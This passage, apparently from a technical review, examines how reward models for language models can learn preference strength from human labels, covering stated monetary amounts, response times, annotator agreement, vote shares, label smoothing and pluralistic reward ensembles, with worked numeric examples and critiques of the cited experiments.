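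Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons and no disagreement between annotators, the paper proves that for some set of values, every training method produces a model that is worse than the best attainable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is also a worst case, but the kind of values that cause it are familiar. Suppose a model can answer either directly or with careful checking. On nine easy problems, both answers are correct and the direct one is slightly nicer to read, so it is worth 1 and the careful one 0.95. On a tenth, hard problem, the direct answer is wrong and worth 0, and the careful one is worth 1. The direct strategy wins nine comparisons out of ten, but its total value is 9, compared with 9.55 for the careful strategy.

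Zhao and colleagues looked for this bias with 50 questions from tests of mathematics and reasoning. For each question, they took two correct answers, one of which included backtracking to check or correct earlier work. They used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, in place of a human annotator, and it chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. The experiment didn't test whether human annotators are more tolerant of visible checking.

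A developer may not need a strength label for every pair. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that keeps the worst-case loss below a constant factor, however many strategies there are, using a number of strength questions that grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Annotators could, for instance, flag especially bad responses or state the size of a few preferences, but how to design these questions for real annotators remains an open question.

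The proof also assumes that every label correctly records the better response. Real choices vary, and Skalse and colleagues proved that the error rate can reveal how strong a preference is when people choose according to a known formula. Zhao and colleagues reply that developers usually can't verify the formula, and that some formulas hide strength even when everyone follows them exactly. In their example, the values are Bradley and Terry's original positive numbers, so a response worth $u_1$ beats one worth $u_2$ with probability $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$. A response worth 100 then gets 91 percent of the votes against one worth 10, as does a response worth 1 against one worth 0.1. Unlimited votes would show that the better response is worth ten times as much in both pairs, but not that the difference is 90 in one pair and 0.9 in the other. The error rate reveals the size of the difference only if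 the logistic function applies to differences in value, as the standard reward model assumes.

Whitfill and Slocum assume that the only preferences to satisfy are the developer's. This makes the theorem more striking, since it doesn't depend on people disagreeing, but the remedy becomes harder because several labellers must supply numbers that represent one person's values.

### Asking for a price

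Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask people what an improvement is worth in money. They prove that if people state an amount for every pair of responses to every prompt, a reward model fitted to those amounts leads to the best available model. The theorem requires the developer's values to add up across prompts, so it doesn't apply to a developer who cares about consistency between answers. It also requires value to be linear in money, so that one improvement priced at $5 is worth exactly as much as five priced at $1. That is reasonable for small sums, but less so for dangerous medical advice, where the answer may depend on what a person can afford.

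The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, has more than 25,000 judgments on response pairs from Chatbot Arena and from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic released. The five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, earned about $15 an hour plus bonuses for agreement. For each pair, they put the better response on top and typed the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. They reported that choosing a response and giving an amount took 6 to 10 percent longer than only choosing. On a small shared set, they agreed with each other about 67 percent of the time.

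Two randomly drawn examples suggest that the amounts reflect how much better one response is than the other. In one, a user asked about common data structures. One response explained several of them and the other was only a spreadsheet error message, and the labeller valued the improvement at 6.34. In the other example, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" adequately, and the labeller valued the improvement at 0.13.

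The labellers didn't actually pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum answer that experimental economists have often found stated and real payments to be fairly similar. The strength reading also still works if people exaggerate every amount by the same factor, since that only changes the unit. But the labels would be distorted if people exaggerated more for some improvements than for others, for example by overstating the value of safety because they won't have to pay for it. The labellers also didn't write the prompts, so a person with no medical problem has to imagine what a correct answer would be worth to someone who has one.

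Labellers also use the money scale differently, so Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This is right if one labeller habitually gives larger amounts than another for the same improvement. But if a labeller's amounts vary widely because they happened to receive more medical questions, the division makes corrections to those answers look less valuable than they are. Each pair in the training data had only one labeller, so the data can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

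The dataset also mixes two scales. Some labels are amounts of money, and others give the value of an improvement relative to a reference improvement with a value of 1. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) warns that different forms of feedback don't automatically share a scale. The paper is about judgments made by language models, but the warning applies here too. The amounts can also be incoherent even when the order of the responses is consistent. If a person would pay $3 to get B instead of C and $2 to get A instead of B, they should be willing to pay $5 to get A instead of C. A developer could include some triples of this kind to check whether the amounts add up.

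Whitfill and Slocum offer two statistical checks, and neither is convincing. They found that the amounts cluster more tightly around the middle than a logistic distribution would, and took this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. But that model describes the noise in a single comparison, not how strengths vary from one pair to the next. They also found that a model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on winners. The first model has an advantage in this test even if the amounts are mostly noise, because it can keep its predictions close to the average.

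### Three experiments with stated amounts

In the most informative experiment, Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers to choose between whole models, which is the kind of preference the theorem is about. The models in each pair differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to weigh them all. For each prompt, labellers picked a winner and stated how much they preferred it, and then they said which model they preferred overall. Ordinary DPO, using the winners, put more weight on the preferred model in 83.3 percent of 401 cases. CDPO, a version of DPO that fits reward gaps to the stated amounts, did so in 90.3 percent.

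The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. CDPO's choice was acceptable to the labeller in 44 of them and DPO's in 16. These add up to more than 48 because labellers sometimes liked both models equally, which implies 12 ties. In the other 36 cases, CDPO was right 32 times and DPO 4 times. This is good evidence that the amounts contain information about trade-offs that the winners alone do not. However, the test favoured CDPO because the same people supplied the amounts and the final verdicts, and someone who has just assigned amounts to three improvements may add them up to reach a verdict. The researchers had also piloted several designs and expanded this one after it looked promising.

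In the second experiment, Whitfill and Slocum used a reward model in place of human labelers. They took response pairs from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and treated the reward model's scores as the true values. They then trained a language model with seven billion parameters on either the exact score differences (CDPO) or only their signs (DPO). The average score rose 50 percent more from the starting model with CDPO than with DPO, and CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Because CDPO was trained on exact differences in the same score used to evaluate it, the result indicates how much perfect strength labels could help, but labels from people would be much noisier.

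The third experiment used the amounts from human labellers in CardinalPrefs, with the same training recipe. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs on which each trained model favoured the labeller's choice, followed by its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
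| Pairs weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard wins | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better on pairs where more was at stake and worse on style, as the theory predicts. But across all pairs, both models did barely better than chance. Whitfill and Slocum describe the Arena-Hard result as almost 55 percent more wins. That is correct as a relative increase, but the win rate rose by only 2.1 percentage points, and CDPO still lost about 94 percent of its battles. They reported no error bars for these comparisons.

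The results also depend heavily on $\beta$, which sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference policy. With $\beta$ at 0.01 instead of 0.1, CDPO's accuracy on all pairs was 65 percent and DPO's was 50 percent. At 0.25, both scored 34 percent, which is worse than random guessing. CDPO matched or beat DPO at every setting, but the accuracies varied so much that the size of its advantage is hard to trust. On TruthfulQA, MMLU and AGIEval, which test factual knowledge and reasoning, the two methods scored within half a percentage point of each other.

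### Why fast choices suggest strong preferences

Response time is attractive because any labelling website can record it without asking the annotator anything. The usual explanation for its link with preference strength is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) applies this model to reward models. In the drift-diffusion model, a person accumulates evidence for one response or the other until the total reaches a threshold. The evidence drifts towards the better response at a speed equal to the difference in value, $r$, while random noise pushes it back and forth. The evidence therefore tends to reach the threshold sooner when the difference is larger.

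If the thresholds are at $+a$ and $-a$, the probability of choosing the first response and the average decision time are

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2ar}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a\tanh(ar)}{r},$$

where $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and the average time is $a^2$ when $r$ is zero. The choice probability alone is the Bradley–Terry formula, with log-odds of $2ar$. If we code a choice of the first response as +1 and of the second as −1, the average choice is $\tanh(ar)$. Dividing this by the average time gives $r/a$, so with $a = 1$ the strength of preference is simply the average choice divided by the average time.

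| Difference in value, $r$ | Share choosing the better response | Average decision time ($a = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

The vote share hardly changes between the last two rows, but the decision time halves. Decision times are therefore most useful when votes are nearly unanimous, because that is when votes give the least information about strength. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for reward models that are linear in the features of the responses, the error of an estimate from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially if the estimate also uses decision times.

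The formula leaves out the time spent reading. Sawarni and colleagues add a separate term for it and note that in language tasks it may depend on the text. Their training loss limits the effect of small errors in the assumed reading time, but reading a long answer can take far longer than the decision. The threshold $a$ also causes a problem because it represents caution, which differs between people. With a value difference of 1, an annotator with a threshold of 2 takes about two and a half times as long on average as one with a threshold of 1. Anyone who judged strength by speed alone would wrongly conclude that the more cautious annotator had a weaker preference.

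Sawarni and colleagues used no response times from people in their experiments. In their most realistic test, they took images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of preferences between generated images, scored them with an existing reward model, and simulated both choices and response times from the diffusion formulas. Their method recovered the scores more accurately than training on choices alone, which confirms that it works when choices and times follow the diffusion model. To support the model itself, *ResponseRank* cites experiments in which people choosing between foods decided faster when one was clearly more appealing, but it also cites work in which slow choices reflected hard deliberation between highly valued options.

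### Ranking comparisons by speed or agreement

*ResponseRank* is designed for signals of preference strength that are too unreliable to convert into numbers. It uses only the order of the signals, and only among comparisons similar enough for the order to mean something.

1. The developer sorts the comparisons into groups, called strata. One stratum might contain a single annotator's choices between texts of similar length, so that slow readers compete only with themselves.
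2. Within each stratum, the developer writes every comparison with the winner first and ranks the comparisons by apparent strength. The fastest choice goes on top, or the choice on which annotators agreed most.
3. An artificial item with a fixed score of zero, the anchor, goes at the bottom of the ranking.
4. Training adjusts the reward model until its reward gaps make this ranking likely.

If the gaps in a stratum are $s_1, \dots, s_k$, from the supposedly strongest preference to the weakest, the method sets the probability of the ranking to

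$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + e^{s_j} + e^{s_{j+1}} + \dots + e^{s_k}}.$$

This is the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking by choosing the top item, then the next from those that remain, and so on. The 1 in the denominator is the anchor. It forces the gaps to be positive, because a negative gap would mean the winner scored lower than the loser.

Suppose the annotator decided faster on the medical pair than on the spelling pair. If the reward model gives the medical pair a gap of 2 and the spelling pair a gap of 1, the ranking has a probability of 0.49 and the loss is 0.72. If the gaps are swapped, the probability drops to 0.22 and the loss rises to 1.53. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.44 in both cases, since it doesn't compare one pair with another. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem doesn't apply to this method because the ranking contains information about which of two improvements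 on different prompts matters more.

With only one comparison in a stratum, the formula becomes $e^{s}/(1+e^{s})$, which is the Bradley–Terry model, so a developer can mix comparisons that have a strength signal with others that don't. In larger strata, the fitted gap is generally not the log-odds of a choice, so the probability reading no longer applies. But if the order of strengths is correct and the items are varied enough, a 1955 theorem by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet shows that the order of all the differences fixes the values up to an added constant and a positive multiplier, which is the freedom the strength reading allows.

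The example also shows a weakness of using speed as a signal. A labeler may spot a misspelling in a second but need a minute to find the dangerous sentence in a long medical answer. The ranking would then put the spelling correction first, and the method would learn that it matters more than the dangerous sentence.

### How well the rankings work

*ResponseRank* first reports simulations in which the true values were known. Each run had 50 training comparisons, divided into five groups with different typical response speeds. The simulations generated choices with no errors, with Bradley–Terry noise and with the diffusion model. The method needed 61 to 83 percent as much data as Bradley–Terry training to reach the same accuracy, and its reward gaps followed the true differences more closely. With all the data and Bradley–Terry noise, it predicted 80.8 percent of choices correctly, compared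 with 76.9 percent for Bradley–Terry training. Ranking all five groups together lowered its accuracy to 71.0 percent, so using response times without accounting for the groups' different speeds was worse than not using them at all.

They then used MultiPref, which has four human annotations for each of 10,461 response pairs. It also records the time taken and whether each preference was slight or clear. They trained reward models with eight billion parameters on one randomly chosen winner per pair and ranked the comparisons by different signals. The table gives average scores over 30 runs on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

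| Signal used for the ranking | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2 |
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |

Agreement was the only signal with a clear benefit. Training with it took about 30 percent fewer pairs to reach the final Bradley–Terry score, but each pair needed four annotations. The agreement score also includes stated strength, because it counts a slight preference as half a clear one. With three clear votes for a response and one slight vote against it, the score is (3 − 0.5)/4, or 0.625. When *ResponseRank* used these scores as soft labels in the Bradley–Terry loss, the gain was a statistically insignificant 0.5 points, so the ranking seems to use the information better. But people may not care less about pairs on which they disagree. RewardBench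 2 can't show whether they do, because it only tests whether a model picks good responses.

Using stated strength led to a gain of 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Annotators chose "slight" more often than "clear", so a third of the comparisons could not be paired with one of a different strength, and only their winners were used.

Response time did no better than a random order, and both did much worse than ordinary training. *ResponseRank* explains this by showing that time was more closely related to text length than to agreement. For a typical annotator, time had a correlation of 0.47 with length but only −0.08 with agreement, which shrank to −0.05 after controlling for length. MultiPref's annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their answers, and the recorded time covers all of this work. *ResponseRank* suggests that speed may be more informative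 when people make a single quick choice, which is plausible, but the paper does not show this for text.

A smaller experiment in *ResponseRank* tested whether strength labels improve a policy trained against the reward model. It used three simulated walking or swimming robots and a simulated driving task, and ranked comparisons by the true difference in reward. Without added noise, policies trained with the ranking method earned higher average rewards in three of the four tasks. But each average came from only five runs, and the confidence intervals overlapped in all four tasks.

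### Answers without a settled preference

All these methods assume there is a preference to measure. In the ICML paper *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is often false. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many had no opinion but answered anyway.

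Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotations into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no preference. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A measurement artefact comes from a misread task or a badly worded question. Only a genuine preference is reasonably stable over time and across wordings.

They searched for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets with 100-point ratings. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points, and found that 20 percent of the pairs from PRISM and 36 percent of those from PluriHarms were inconsistent. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety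 systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where the prompt and response were identical. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, four to be measurement artefacts and one to be a genuine but unsettled preference. They had selected only inconsistent cases, so these proportions don't show that most annotations are non-attitudes.

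When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. Consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than inconsistent ones. The researchers conclude that the noise skews ratings in one direction, so it won't simply average out. But consistency doesn't prove that a rating is right. Someone who gives every prompt a 100 is perfectly consistent, and annotators like that could be enough to link consistency with high harm ratings.

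A defender of the probability reading can accept much of this. If an annotator chooses A over B in 75 percent of contexts, a reward gap that predicts 75 percent is correct whether or not the annotator holds a stable view. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a weak preference can be reasonable when the person is weighing legitimate considerations. They object when the person has no preference, or when the answer depends on features the model shouldn't learn, such as wording or the order of the responses. They argue that a better noise model wouldn't be enough to account for these cases because they need different treatment: a developer should discard non-attitudes but rewrite a confusing question.

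Unreliable annotation affects labels of preference strength more than labels of which response won. A person might rate a greeting at 10 one day and 100 the next but still always prefer it to a rude reply. A comparison would record that preference correctly, while typed numbers can carry the whole fluctuation into the training data. When response time is used to measure strength, an annotator who has no opinion and clicks at once looks like someone with a strong preference. *ResponseRank* suggests that careless fast annotators may be one reason why ranking all of MultiPref by speed did worse than a random order on held-out pairs.

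The cheapest safeguard that Ghafouri and colleagues propose is to repeat a small share of the questions in a later session. It is not yet known whether filtering or weighting annotations by the results improves reward models. For stated amounts, repetition would at least show how much of the difference between 0.13 and 6.34 remains when annotators answer the same questions again.

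## Training on the share of people who prefer each response

A developer who doesn't trust annotators' statements of how much they prefer a response can measure the preference by counting votes. If 7 out of 10 annotators prefer the first response of a pair, the developer can train the reward model on the soft label 0.7 instead of recording only that the first response won. The vote share is the natural target on the probability reading, because it is what the reward gap should predict.

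### From votes to a reward gap

With a soft label, the Bradley–Terry loss weights the term for each response winning by that response's share of the votes. As before, the loss is lowest when the reward gap $d$ equals the log-odds of the vote share. For 7 votes out of 10, that gap is 0.85. The loss is 0.61 at this gap, compared with 0.69 at a gap of 0 and 0.73 at a gap of 2, so training narrows gaps that are too large and widens those that are too small. With only ten votes, the estimated log-odds are very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.69.

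Training on the ten votes as separate labels has the same optimum as training on the vote share. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) points out that drawing one vote at random in each pass through the data gives the same loss on average as using the full vote share, and only adds noise to individual training steps.

When every vote goes to the same response, whether there is one vote or ten, no finite reward difference is optimal. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) give an example in *Iterative Data Smoothing* where response A has a true score of 1 and responses B and C have true scores of 0. Annotators compare A with B a thousand times and A with C once. If C wins that one comparison, which happens with probability 0.27, the best-fitting scores place C infinitely far above A.

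Reward models trained on single votes still produce moderate gaps, partly because a neural network generalises across pairs. Suppose 100 pairs, with one vote each, contrast a detailed answer with a terse one, and the detailed answer wins 70 votes. A network that can tell the answers apart only by their level of detail will give every pair a gap of 0.85. A network that can memorise each pair will keep widening the gaps, so their size also depends on when training stops. Zhu and colleagues prove that if every response has its own score and all scores start out equal, the gap after one training step is proportional to the difference in net wins. One lucky win therefore creates only a small gap. But after that step, 700 votes to 300 produce a gap a hundred times as large as 7 votes to 3, although the vote share is the same.

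A penalty on large scores also keeps gaps finite, but the penalty then determines their size. If the loss includes $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared scores, a single unopposed vote gives a gap of 2.1 when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and 3.9 when $\lambda$ is 0.01. A gap of 3.9 would normally mean that 98 people in 100 prefer the response, but here it results from one vote and an arbitrary choice of $\lambda$.

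Label smoothing changes the winner's label from 1 to $1-\varepsilon$, so the best-fitting reward gap for a single vote is finite, at $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. Majority voting instead treats every divided vote as unanimous. The table gives the best-fitting gap for a pair fitted on its own, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| Votes | Vote share | Each vote smoothed | Majority label | Majority label smoothed |
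|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 3 | 0.85 | 0.66 | Infinite | 2.20 |
| 98 to 2 | 3.89 | 2.03 | Infinite | 2.20 |
| 10 to 0 | Infinite | 2.20 | Infinite | 2.20 |
| 1 to 0 | Infinite | 2.20 | Infinite | 2.20 |

Smoothing each vote shrinks large reward gaps more than small ones, while smoothing the majority label removes the differences in gap size between pairs. In *GRAM* (2025), a form of label smoothing raised a reward model's accuracy from 68.4 to 70.6 percent on one test and from 82.1 to 83.6 percent on another. Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward, so these gains could have occurred even if the probabilities were badly distorted.

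Developers often use smoothing because some labels are wrong, but wrong labels have already made the gaps smaller. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer a response and accidents reverse 10 percent of the labels. The observed share is then 66 percent and the gap 0.66. Smoothing reduces it further, to 0.52. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose a loss that undoes the reversals on average. If $\ell(d) = -\log\sigma(d)$ is the ordinary loss for the recorded winner, theirs is

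$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-d)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

In the example, this recovers the gap of 0.85. It requires knowing the true rate of reversals, which Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning by cross-validation, and it assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. It also worsens the problem of single votes, because the subtracted term keeps growing as the gap widens, so the loss for one vote falls without limit.

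Zhu and colleagues instead let the labels change during training. After each pass, they move every label part of the way towards the model's own prediction. The reward gap for pairs with many votes gets close to the right value before their labels have moved much, while the gap for pairs with few votes stays near zero. In a test that used a larger reward model as the source of truth, ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes, but this method kept improving. However, under their equations, training can settle only where the gap is zero for every pair, so the developer still has to stop training in time.

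### Why people split 70 to 30

A gap of 0.85 predicts the next vote well whatever caused the disagreement, but the right way to handle the disagreement depends on its cause. The table describes three groups of 100 people, each of which gives A 70 votes on average.

| Source of the split | How people choose | Change their answer when asked again | Pass a check question with an obvious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
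| Firm disagreement | 70 always choose A, 30 always choose B | 0% | 100% |
| Uncertainty | Everyone chooses A 70% of the time | 42% | 100% |
| Carelessness | 40 read carefully and choose A, 60 click at random | 30% | 70% |

In the last group, everyone who read the responses preferred A, so a developer would be right to want a much larger gap. In the first group, a developer who widened the gap would be ignoring 30 people who know what they want. The developer can't tell from the votes on this pair which group answered.

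*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why annotators disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They disagreed about the winner in 39 percent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2's, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Length contributed to 38 percent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, annotators had to choose between a reply of 356 words and one of 53. Different interpretations of an unclear prompt contributed to 20 percent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 22 percent in HelpSteer2, and errors in the responses contributed to 14 and 24 percent.

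Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from personal taste rather than annotator error. They have good evidence that people had something to disagree about, but weaker evidence that people held firm views. They inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the responses, which can show that two responses differ in length but not whether that difference influenced anyone. Other work puts more weight on bad labels. For example, *RE-PO* lists low-effort feedback, varying expertise and inconsistent instructions among the sources of error in large datasets.

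The same researchers trained Bradley–Terry reward models with eight billion parameters on MultiPref. For pairs on which nobody opposed the majority's choice, the average predicted probability was 0.79 after training on majority labels and 0.67 after training on all the votes. Keeping the dissenting votes made the model less confident, as it should. But a small reward gap did not help identify the pairs that divided people in either case, scoring 0.46 and 0.44 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. One likely reason is that gaps are also small when people agree that two responses are equally good. Reward models that predict a spread as well as a mean scored 0.62.

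### A mild majority against a strong minority

Even perfectly careful votes don't record how much each person cares. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an aid programme for low-income students. The others may need the grants to afford college.

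Suppose answer A leaves out the grants and answer B explains them. For 70 users out of 100, A is better by 1, and for the other 30, B is better by 10. A gets 70 percent of the votes, so its reward is 0.85 higher than B's. But replacing A with B would gain the 30 users a total of 300 and lose the other 70 a total of 70, an average benefit of 2.3 per user. If one person's gain can be weighed against another's loss, the reward gap has the wrong sign as a measure of preference strength, and collecting more votes would not correct it.

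When a prompt has several responses, the fitted scores follow a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average vote share against the other responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry model with unlimited data puts the responses in the order of their Borda counts. The reason is that the loss is lowest when

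$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_b P(a \succ b)$$

for every response $a$, so that its predicted wins add up to its actual wins. The left side is larger for responses with higher scores, so the response with the most wins must have the highest score.

This explains why B scored higher than A in Xing's example of limited attention, although 60 percent preferred A. A's average share is 60 percent, while B's is 64 percent because 88 percent preferred B to C. Without C, A would lead B by 0.41, since the Borda count favours the majority's choice when there are only two responses. The gap between two responses can therefore change sign because of a third that the annotators happened to see.

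Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count averages percentiles. It replaces the value each person places on a response with the share of responses that person likes less. A student who depends on the grants can rank B first but can't show how much more they value it than the other responses. This can be an advantage, because giving full weight to intensity would give more influence to the people with the most extreme preferences.

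The scores do rank responses by average value if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response. This condition is fairly natural, but the grant example violates it because people's values for B vary far more than their values for A. No algorithm can fix this using comparisons alone. If A were better by 10 for the 70 users and B were better by 1 for the other 30, every vote would be the same, but A would be much better on average.

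The same person can produce this kind of disagreement by following different instructions. In Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, annotators judged some pairs by which response was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52.4 percent of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 3.7 percent, and the combined one 25.1 percent. The model trained only on harmlessness was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer to an ordinary prompt. The remedy here is to record which instruction each annotator received, because more votes under mixed instructions would not reveal it.

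### Votes that no single reward can reproduce

Pooled preferences can violate the Bradley–Terry formula even if every annotator follows it. Suppose one annotator gives responses A, B and C the scores 2, 0 and 0, and another gives them 2, 2 and 0. The first prefers A to B with probability 0.88, and the second is indifferent, so A's pooled share against B is 0.69. B's share against C is also 0.69, and A's against C is 0.88. The log-odds of these shares are 0.80, 0.80 and 2. If a single reward explained all three shares, the first two log-odds would add up to the third, but they add up to only 1.60. This happens even though the two annotators never prefer opposite responses, because pooling averages their probabilities rather than their score differences.

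With stronger disagreement, the pooled votes can form a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Three equal groups with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB would vote this way. The log-odds of each majority preference is 0.69, so the sum around the cycle is 2.08, but reward differences around a cycle always sum to zero. The best-fitting single reward gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

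Dong and colleagues divide the resulting error into two parts. A reward model turns a response into a list of numbers, its representation, then computes a score from them. The embedding loss comes from differences between responses that the representation doesn't capture, and the agreement cost comes from votes that no set of scores can reproduce. A richer representation reduces the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost, because it reveals more of the conflict among votes. In experiments on simulated votes, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total error was often lowest for a medium-sized representation.

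A richer representation that contains everything in the coarser one can't raise the reward model's lowest possible error, because the model can always reproduce the coarser model's scores. In the cyclic example, a representation that fails to distinguish A from C leads to the same three equal scores as one that separates all the responses. The error only moves from the first category to the second. A rise in total error with richer representations therefore points to imperfect fitting.

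### Using several rewards instead of one

Three equally weighted rewards, one for each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, reproduce the cycle, giving exactly two thirds on every pair. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the weighted share of rewards that score a response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The weighted share depends only on the sign of each reward's gap, so the ensemble predicts probabilities while its members need only satisfy the rank-only reading.

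Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with known vote shares. But an approximately calibrated ensemble can be small no matter how many annotators there are, just as a small poll can estimate the views of a large population. If each annotator's choices follow some reward and the developer could draw $k$ of these rewards at random, the expected squared error in the predicted vote share for a pair of responses would be at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 rewards, the typical error would be at most about 10 percentage points.

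Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove extreme rewards from an ensemble with a limited loss of calibration, but the guarantee is weak in practice. In their least divided dataset, the majority's choice gets 84 percent of the votes on average, so even the best reward disagrees with a random annotator 16 percent of the time. If an outlier is a reward that disagrees at least 80 percent of the time, five times as often as the best reward, the theorem still allows outliers to make up a quarter of the ensemble.

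The ensemble method trains the first reward model on the vote shares, trains each later one on the remaining error, and then readjusts the weights. It was tested with eight-billion-parameter models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and a set of Reddit summaries. On new prompts, two to four rewards matched the vote shares better than any single ranking could. But a single ranking is a weak baseline, because it treats a 70–30 pair as 100–0, a squared error of 0.09, while one Bradley–Terry reward with a gap of 0.85 predicts 70 percent. The result therefore doesn't show that an ensemble predicts votes better than a single well-fitted Bradley–Terry reward.

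The stronger reason to use an ensemble is that a developer can train a separate policy on each reward, then show users several answers or let them choose a policy. The rewards in the experiments did rank responses differently, but they don't necessarily represent real groups of people. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of preferences produce the same vote shares. The 70–30 split also remains ambiguous under this method. If 60 people out of 100 click at random and the rest prefer A, a calibrated ensemble still gives 30 percent of its weight to rewards that favour B, even though nobody prefers B.

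### Treating "slightly better" as a vote share

Collecting many votes per pair is expensive, and some developers already have graded labels that they barely use. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Llama 3's developers asked annotators to choose among four degrees of preference, then merged the top two and discarded the rest. Liu and colleagues propose treating such a label as an estimate of the vote share. They assign 1 to "better", 0.75 to "slightly better" and 0.5 to "the same", and use these numbers as soft labels in the usual loss.

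The method assumes that, for every pair, the average label across annotators equals the population's vote share. For example, suppose 80 percent of people prefer a response and annotators can only answer "better", "the same" or "worse". The assumption holds if 60 percent say "better" and 40 percent say "the same". Graded labels then have the same optimum as single votes, and Liu and colleagues prove that they never increase Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a model can fit random noise.

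In their experiments, they treated a large reward model's probabilities as the true ones and generated labels from them at different levels of detail. The table gives the RewardBench accuracy of two smaller reward models trained on these labels.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
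| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a middle option produced most of the benefit. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, every label type gave 93 to 94 percent accuracy. The simulated labels were built to satisfy the assumption, so the experiment shows what graded labels could achieve if annotators used them as vote shares.

Real annotators probably use "slightly better" to describe their own preference. In the college example, the 70 well-off users would call A slightly better, a label of 0.75, and the other 30 would call B better, a label of 0. The average label is then 0.525 instead of 0.7, and the reward gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.10. The smaller gap predicts the vote poorly and still has the wrong sign as a measure of average benefit. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75 percent of the population would prefer the response.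 A student who badly needs the grants would then have to label the answer that omits them as slightly better if most other users would prefer it.

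## Putting strength labels into the training loss

Liu and colleagues treated "slightly better" as an estimate of how other people would vote. Other developers take it as a report of how much better the preferred response is, and change the loss so that stronger labels have more influence. They do this in several ways, each of which leads to a different reward gap from the same labels.

### One pair under five losses

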